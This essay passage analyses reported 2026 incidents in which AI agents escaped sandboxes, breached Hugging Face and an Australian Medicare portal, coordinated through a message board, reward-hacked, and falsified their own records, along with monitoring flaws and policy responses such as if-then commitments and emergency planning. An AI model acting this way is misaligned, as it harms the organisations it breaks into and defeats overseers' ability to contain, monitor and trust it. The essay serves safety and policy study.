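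Nearly everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at the company and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them over a thousand full transcripts but could remove any non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's repairs.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. A Medicare statistics website blocked its access to some of the information, so the agent broke in and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

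OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for about 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. In late September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach and a review. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

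Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". That seems right, since a mistaken early warning takes the recipient a few hours to check. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

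The Medicare incident was small, but it matters because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a difficult cybersecurity task and fewer restrictions than usual. The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public models, but its task was ordinary research.

### Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI in September

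Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. By then METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

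On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was using a stored copy of the web to try to identify who wrote a blog post. It got past the network restrictions and sent a public chatbot a test question, followed by 18 requests for help. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand. Within about five days, OpenAI published a report and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

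| Incident | Began | Company discovered it after | Company disclosed it after | First change in practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11 July, with signs from May | 9 days | 10 days | Test stopped after about 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 54 days | 83 days, to the agency | Government review after about 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's tests | April | at most 4 months | 3 to 4 months | Tests halted by 31 August |
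| OpenAI in September | 20 September | 15 minutes | about 5 days | Run stopped after 2.5 hours |

### What the tests had assumed

OpenAI seems to have made three assumptions in the July tests. It expected each agent to work alone, so it did not prepare for hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. It expected an agent without internet access to stay inside the sandbox. And it treated public release as the dangerous moment, so its strongest safeguards were in place for customers but not for the tests.

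The third assumption probably did the most harm. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. The company estimates its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight for the investigation.

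The responders of early July also seem to have seen the problem too narrowly. They treated it as a break-in, a familiar kind of problem, and repaired the software. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered, although the internal team had seen some of the communication in late May. Kasper Instruments made a similar mistake when it blamed its customers' processing for a fault in a new kind of machine.

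In its technical report, OpenAI now tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that the limits of human attention will slow it down. It calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", but also says that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that fundamentals such as limiting each user's access matter as much as ever. These statements can both be true, because a company may need to change its assumptions about attackers while keeping most of its existing defences.

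### Whether the repairs were new

The repairs of 5 and 6 July applied the old response on a larger scale. Staff closed particular flaws in a system meant to contain agents, and the agents found others within a day or so of the restart. Some of these agents had trained during the weeks when the unofficial message board was working, and OpenAI thinks that training rewarded related kinds of cheating. Closing individual flaws would not have removed the agents' habit of looking for them.

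After July, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes by adding layers of isolation and reducing the routes to the internet. It also changed how it supervised the agents. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in every training run and test where they can use tools. It is training agents to stop and report when a task seems impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

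The work on impossible tasks may achieve the most for the effort involved. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could report that a task was impossible without being penalised would have had much less reason to look elsewhere.

Adding layers of isolation helps less than one might expect. If 20,000 agents try to get out and each layer stops 99% of those that reach it, one layer lets 200 through and two independent layers let two through. But in July the agents told each other what worked, so one success could become hundreds. The layers also have to be independent, because the second adds nothing if the same flaw defeats both.

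The September incident tested these repairs after less than a month. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Before the training run, OpenAI had written a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would notice if it did.

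The first half of that was the assumption that had failed in July. The second half was an improvement because it allowed for that assumption being wrong. It worked this time, but OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were. Reviewers had sometimes seen that an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, and concluded from this that it had also failed to get out.

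The training signal had also correctly penalised the agent's behaviour in September, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Penalising the agent after each attempt evidently did not prevent this one. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping the original run, with internet access barred. It said its agents had found no trivial route to the internet that they could also hide from its monitors.

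On 22 October METR and Redwood said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The agents in July had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitoring is a real substitute for relying on containment, but agents may learn to evade it as well.

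### Pauses, pledges and an accord

In February 2026, before any of these incidents, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic could reasonably argue that if it stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead, but if several leading companies each reasoned this way, none of them would stop.

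Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

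OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the most telling of these. The company had announced internally that it would release the model the next month, but it dropped the release because of how the model behaved in tests, although no new disaster had forced it to. The pauses were more like what any company does after an accident, although OpenAI says they caused significant cost and delay.

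On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The idea has some merit, since METR and Redwood found flaws in their pilot review that OpenAI had left unfixed. An embedded evaluator in place in late May might also have asked why agents were leaving each other notes. The value of the arrangement depends largely on whether evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission.

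OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days earlier (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). If such rules required safety cases, someone outside the company would need to challenge the assumptions in them. OpenAI's case for the September run was wrong about a basic fact, and a longer version of the same argument would not have corrected the error.

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI was following its own rules might well have passed the company in June, because it had tested and approved the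 sandbox that failed.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Who could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training | August and September | OpenAI, which resumed both times |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training | August | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September | Each company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | September | OpenAI |
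| White House accord | September | Any company that signed |

The companies were much quicker than governments, but they can undo every one of these measures by themselves.

### Governments from October to December

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the accord, it binds companies whether or not they agree to it. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November.

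Australia moved from a review towards legislation. At the time of the hearing on 6 October, the government was considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages on 23 November, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Mandatory reporting would address the month-long delay between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email. It would do less about the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. To shorten that delay, the government needs a monitored inbox and a rule about whom to tell next.

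By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Information Age reported that, in the week before the Australian hearing, the company said its review of past activity was costing more than half a million US dollars a day. This spending shows that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but newspapers that feared the internet also spent heavily and then ran their websites like print editions. OpenAI's new rules about who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it are better evidence that it has changed how it works.

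### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger* offers another explanation for incidents like these, one that doesn't involve a new kind of threat. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights and had recorded it openly. Each time a shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the freezing weather, but managers overruled them.

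Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they see the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, and the managers who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe.

NASA's mistake with the seals was different from missing a change in kind. The seals were no more dangerous in principle than before, but NASA had gradually lowered its standard, and it could have prevented the accident by keeping to the original one. On 11 September 2001 the FAA's staff mostly followed their standard for hijackings, and following it more strictly would not have saved anyone. An organisation that confuses these two failures may enforce a useless rule more firmly, or throw out a good rule that it should have followed.

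Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They identify four causes:

- commercial pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow down
- past success looks like proof of safety
- warnings get lost between departments
- regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee

Besides *Challenger*, they study the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

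The third cause fits OpenAI's account well, since a team saw the message board in May and the leaders handling the July incident did not understand its significance. The fourth is also plausible, because AI companies write, run and enforce most of their own tests, just as Boeing's employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting of incidents and an independent body like the one that investigates American air accidents. Such a body would be useful because METR's investigation, though independent, depended on an invitation.

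Their evidence for drift itself is thinner. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them fully, and they accept that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. For AI companies they rely largely on published research, staff departures and OpenAI's report. To show normalisation, one would want internal records in which staff first treated some behaviour as alarming and then, after several harmless repetitions, stopped doing so. The decision of 27 June to let a test continue might belong to such a series, though a single decision doesn't establish a pattern. OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem, and people who see agents cheat every week could easily mistake a new form of cheating for more of the same.

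Two other events don't fit the theory well. Anthropic dropped its pledge openly and gave a competitive reason, which looks more like a deliberate trade-off than unnoticed drift, though commercial pressure may contribute to both. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to release it.

### Did they learn?

The five conditions for recognising a shift, drawn from cases such as the convoys and swine flu, were mostly present at OpenAI before July. The company had studied reward hacking for a decade, so it had at least part of a rival model. It also had a good discriminating indicator in messages between agents, which should have been very surprising under the old threat model, where agents worked in isolation. A false alarm would have done little harm, because stopping one test wastes only some computing time. OpenAI also had a substitute response ready,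 since it already used monitors elsewhere.

OpenAI lacked a reliable path from the people who saw the signs to someone who would act on them. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, a February 2026 commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, distinguishes failures of detection from failures of action. OpenAI had both. In late May the observation did not reach the right people, and on 27 June it reached people who could have advised stopping the test but did not.

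The favourable reading is that OpenAI learned within weeks. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet. In September, the alert took 15 minutes. The July agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, while the September agent sent 19 messages to a chatbot. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its ordinary product safeguards could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, much of the solution was to apply existing protections where they had been missing, and the threat had changed largely in degree.

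On the unfavourable reading, incidents recurred because part of the old threat model survived. OpenAI wrote in August that agents could work around technical controls, yet in September it was running a model on the assumption that the controls would keep the model offline. It had published its 30-minute rule less than four weeks before staff took two and a half hours to stop that run. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so staff may not have broken it, but in that case the company had misjudged how severe this alert was. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because if 700 attackers became seven, those seven could still tell others what they had found.

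The first reading seems more accurate for monitoring, which improved a great deal, and the second for isolation, where agents kept finding new routes. The comparison between July and September covers only two incidents, which involved different tasks, and OpenAI supplied most of the figures for both. Governments have had less chance to show what they learned. Australia heard about its breach only because the company responsible sent an email, and in early December it was still preparing a law that might require companies to report such breaches.

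## What preparing for transformative AI would require

If Australia's parliament writes its planned AI safety law with the Medicare breach in mind, it may tie companies to rules that suit one kind of accident. If it waits until the danger is clearer, a much worse incident may happen first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess, so governments risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait.

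The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and more than 100 other experts used research published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control. That may still be true, but five months after their report came out, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. An emergency telephone line is worth having even if a disaster is very unlikely, because it costs little compared with the loss it could avert. Halting AI development would cost far more, so it would need much stronger evidence. Governments and companies can also decide now what they will do if particular evidence appears later.

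### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is an advance decision of this sort: if an AI model can do X, the company must have protection Y in place, and must delay the model until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

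His worked example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If the company could not do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

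Nobody can run that experiment with a real weapon, so Karnofsky suggests harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps. The table turns his example into a complete trigger, using his type of test and his protections. The other details are illustrative.

| Part | Rule | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Novices with the model's help complete harmless versions of the hardest steps | The model recognises a test and does worse on purpose, or the testers don't get the best out of it |
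| Who measures | A government AI institute | The company delays access, or the institute lacks staff |
| Threshold | At least 3 of 60 novices succeed, and clearly more than in a group without the model | The tasks are much easier or harder than making the weapon |
| Action | The company limits the model to vetted users and moves it to secure storage | Users get round the limits, or someone has already published the model |
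| Who orders it | The company's head of safety, or a regulator if the company does nothing | The head of safety answers to someone who wants the release |
| Deadline | Limits within 24 hours, secure storage within 30 days | Nobody has checked whether staff can do it that fast |
| Standing down | The limits end once outside experts have tried for 60 days to get dangerous advice and failed | The experts are too few or too rushed, or officials keep the limits out of habit |

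The threshold trades off missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose no novice succeeds without the model. If its help gives each novice a 10% chance, a trial of 60 people will produce fewer than the three successes needed to set off the trigger about 5% of the time. If its help gives each novice only a 2% chance, the trial will set off the trigger about 12% of the time. A smaller trial of 20 people, with a threshold of one success, is worse on both counts, missing the danger 12% of the time and raising a false alarm 33% of the time.

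The most realistic test is also the slowest. A model could easily be replaced before a six-month trial of it ends, because the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. Companies therefore mostly use quick tests, such as questions about biology, which are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by setting the trigger to go off when a model seems to be getting close to a dangerous capability.

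He also describes an experiment that needs no AI. Novices attempt the laboratory tasks, some with advice from a human expert in a chat window and others without it. If the advice hardly helps, the fear that chatbots will enable more people to make bioweapons is probably exaggerated. Few AI policy proposals include such a direct test of their threat model.

There is some evidence that companies act on triggers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks containing such commitments that year. But the thresholds differ between companies, most are not numerical, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, and no standard outside audit exists. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*,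 stresses that the frameworks can also give companies a timetable for improving security before their models need it.

A vague trigger for action is easy to ignore once it has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model seemed deceptive. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause. Nobody made those promises, and the right ones are easy to choose in hindsight. Still, a company that had promised to act if a model "seemed deceptive" could have argued for years about whether a laboratory demonstration counted.

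### Planning by capability instead of by scenario

An if-then commitment helps only with a danger that somebody has described. Governments have a similar problem when they rank emergencies by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, as Britain did with its influenza plan. In *capability-based planning*, a government considers a wide range of emergencies and works out what it would need to be able to do in each, without deciding which is most likely. American defence planners have used this method for decades, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried applying it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

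The team began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each they chose three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Three questions give eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one so that the collection would be varied. The American government's 15 national planning scenarios from the 2000s were less varied. Twelve were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them.

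The team then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in public use. In one kind of scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company switch the model off.

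For each capability in each scenario, the team asked:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome?
- How much harm would using it do?

The last question matters because some of the most effective measures, such as cutting off a network, would also hurt many people.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its members did the rating themselves. They treat the results as a demonstration. The capabilities that helped in most scenarios without doing severe harm were getting institutions to act together and organising a joint international response, and both ranked near the top under most of the prioritisation methods the team tried. If this holds up in a larger study, governments could start on coordination before they agree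 about which AI risks are real.

That finding may partly reflect the wording, because a broad ability like getting institutions to act is bound to be useful more often than a narrow one. When the team counted only capabilities that would decisively change a crisis, getting institutions to act qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model in public use, the highest share.

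On average, the government in a loss-of-control scenario needed 62% of the 13 capabilities and could not have improvised them. The figure for cyberattacks was 36%, probably because governments already have people who deal with them. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time.

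Mengesha and colleagues also criticise Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which they say leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. The likelihood limit should exclude few of the AI risks people worry about. Someone who gives an AI disaster a 1% chance over the next ten years thinks it is about 100 times more likely than the limit requires. The time limit is a more serious problem. If officials expect a danger in five years and need four years to prepare, they will add it to the assessment two years too late. But the main sources for both limits date from 2018 and 2021, and the government changed its assessment in 2022, so the limits may have changed too.

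Britain already has a process that could include this work. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, and a red team challenged the results for the first time. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the government treats AI as a chronic risk rather than a possible sudden emergency, and has not said who should work out what an AI emergency would require. Their own method identifies what to have ready but not when to pay for it, and triggers could be used to decide the timing.

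### Companies that don't know each other's plans

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly describe what each company will do about its own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect what happens when prevention fails and several organisations have to respond together. Suppose two companies both plan to deal with an escaped model by asking the same cloud provider to shut it down, and the provider has no staff to do this at night. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so someone would have to compare the organisations' plans to notice the problem.

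Mengesha proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to a shared set of scenarios. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if the conditions they had named were met and they did nothing. Participants would not need to agree on how likely a disaster is. But companies have little reason to join, because each would pay for its own planning while others got most of the benefit. Publishing a plan would also limit a company's freedom to bargain later.

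Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes. If AI companies behave similarly, even a somewhat arbitrary public threshold may work better than a more careful one that nobody has stated.

### Planning for loss of control

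Planners also need to agree on what loss of control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions vary widely. Under a bill in the United States Senate, any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended would count as a loss of control. The OpenAI agent that sent 19 messages to a chatbot in September would meet that definition, but not the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

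Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to stop. *Strict* loss of control does extreme and permanent harm, such as human extinction. The incidents of 2026 all look like deviations. A duty manager can respond to a deviation by stopping a test, but bounded loss of control could require several governments to act together, and only prevention would help against strict loss of control.

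Researchers have drafted AI emergency plans for the United States and China. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counterterrorism and pandemic planning to suggest how the American government could detect and respond to AI threats. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) starts from China's emergency management system, which has had a unified framework since the early 2000s. Building on an existing system could save time, though one designed for earthquakes and epidemics may need new triggers for a threat that spreads through computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments help protect models from theft, since a stolen model is much harder to switch off.

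### What would have to be ready

Before an incident, somebody has to write down the rival models and what people would see if each were true. Government AI institutes and companies' safety teams are best placed to do this. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the intelligence services' practice of "indications and warning" to the problem. The evidence for writing such lists comes mostly from cases like OpenAI's in May, when staff noticed notes between agents but had no agreed view of what they meant. The work takes little labour. If three people spent 20 minutes each on every judgement, rating all 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year. The British government published five possible AI futures in June 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues say these explore what the world might look like more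 than what officials should do.

Reporting is further along. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report certain incidents, including loss of control, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws depend on someone competent being ready to receive the reports, but nobody was when OpenAI's email about Medicare sat unread for 36 hours. Staffing a desk day and night takes five or six people. Employees also need protection if they report something their managers would rather keep quiet.

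The research organisation RAND ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). After a similar simulation, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, one participant said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. OpenAI runs exercises too. According to *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, AI companies' planning for a disaster focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This may be useful, but it won't help anyone restore electricity after a disaster.

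A large exercise takes a lot of staff time. Exercise Cygnus involved more than 950 people for three days, or about 2,850 working days excluding preparation. Britain's experience with Exercise Alice suggests that much of this time is wasted unless someone is required to carry out the agreed actions. An AI exercise would also need AI companies and cloud providers to take part, because they control the machines.

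Legislators would have to delegate some powers beforehand. On 11 September the authority to shoot down airliners reached the military's air defence sector only after the last hijacked aircraft had crashed, and AI agents can act much faster than hijackers. But drastic powers shouldn't rest with whoever is on duty, so one solution is to match each power to the damage a mistake would do. A company's duty engineer could stop any test, since a mistaken stop would waste only computing time. A regulator's duty officer could order a cloud provider to suspend an account for 72 hours, with compensation if the order proved mistaken. Only ministers could order a shutdown that would affect hospitals or banks.

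OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes is a start at the lowest of these levels. Some Republicans, Democrats and companies support a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, but Ya Libnan reports that experts doubt it is possible to turn off all AI systems. The doubt is well founded for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, but a kill switch could still work for models that a company runs on its own computers, if the company tests it regularly.

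The hardest thing to prepare is a substitute response. If a hospital can't work without the AI system that runs its records, no official will want to switch that system off. Hospitals, banks and power companies therefore need to practise working without AI, and perhaps without the internet, for days at a time. Officials would also find it easier to order a shutdown if they knew that people could cope. This preparation would be expensive because organisations would have to maintain equipment and skills they rarely use. In the pilot study, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all ways of containing computing power, models, public services that use models, and infrastructure. That list is short enough for a government to begin work on it.

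### The case against preparing

Governments can abuse emergency powers. An official who can suspend a company's cloud account could use that power against a critic's website or a rival of a favoured company. This objection is especially awkward for people who fear AI, because many of them also fear that AI will concentrate power. Strict limits would help. For example, the law could make an order expire after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it, and require the government to publish its reasons within a month. But limits like these work only where courts are independent, and in other countries the emergency powers might well be more dangerous than AI.

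Early rules can also lock in the wrong threat model. As of 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It did not treat agents leaving each other notes as a separate danger, although this behaviour was the most important early sign of the attack on Hugging Face. Karnofsky admits that today's commitments may look ill-conceived within a year or two, but argues that many threats call for the same protections, such as preventing theft of the model. Expiry dates would also help, because officials would have to defend an old rule to keep it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American planning scenarios of the 2000s had no such check and kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threat had changed. But if the rules change every year, companies will find it hard to plan, and the largest will have the most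 lawyers to influence each revision.

False alarms make people trust later warnings less. If a government has ten independent triggers and each has a 5% chance of going off wrongly in a given year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead people to "cry wolf" and make the public more sceptical about real dangers. Predictions can have the same effect. Many people in the AI industry told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. If none happens by October 2027, people will take their next warning less seriously. The best protection is probably to keep the first response to an alarm small, as the Royal Navy did with a single trial convoy, and to publish what each alarm cost and why it ended.

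Competition is a further difficulty, because voluntary commitments may bind only careful companies while others go ahead. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how readily companies come to want such a clause. Karnofsky concluded that the system would eventually need regulation and probably international agreement, neither of which can be arranged quickly in an emergency.

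### What both camps could accept

Karnofsky thinks that if-then commitments could appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models soon would get protections soon, while the others would expect to do little more than run the tests. This works only if both sides trust the tests, and some people who fear AI will never accept that a test has ruled out the danger.

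Limits on what AI agents may do are easier to agree on. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions and tools its task requires, which is ordinary practice in computer security and would contain a clumsy agent as well as a deceptive one. Incident reporting, secure storage and practice at working without AI would also help against human hackers and power cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor already want governments to invest in resilience. Both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser, and the report treats resilience as an important way to manage harm from AI. People who mainly want their country to lead in AI may agree as well. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive national strategy.

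The two camps are least likely to agree about freely downloadable models, which a company can't recall once people have copied them. But they could agree now on a trial like the one with 60 novices, and on how its result should affect whether a model is published. Agreeing would be much harder after a particular company's model had failed the trial.
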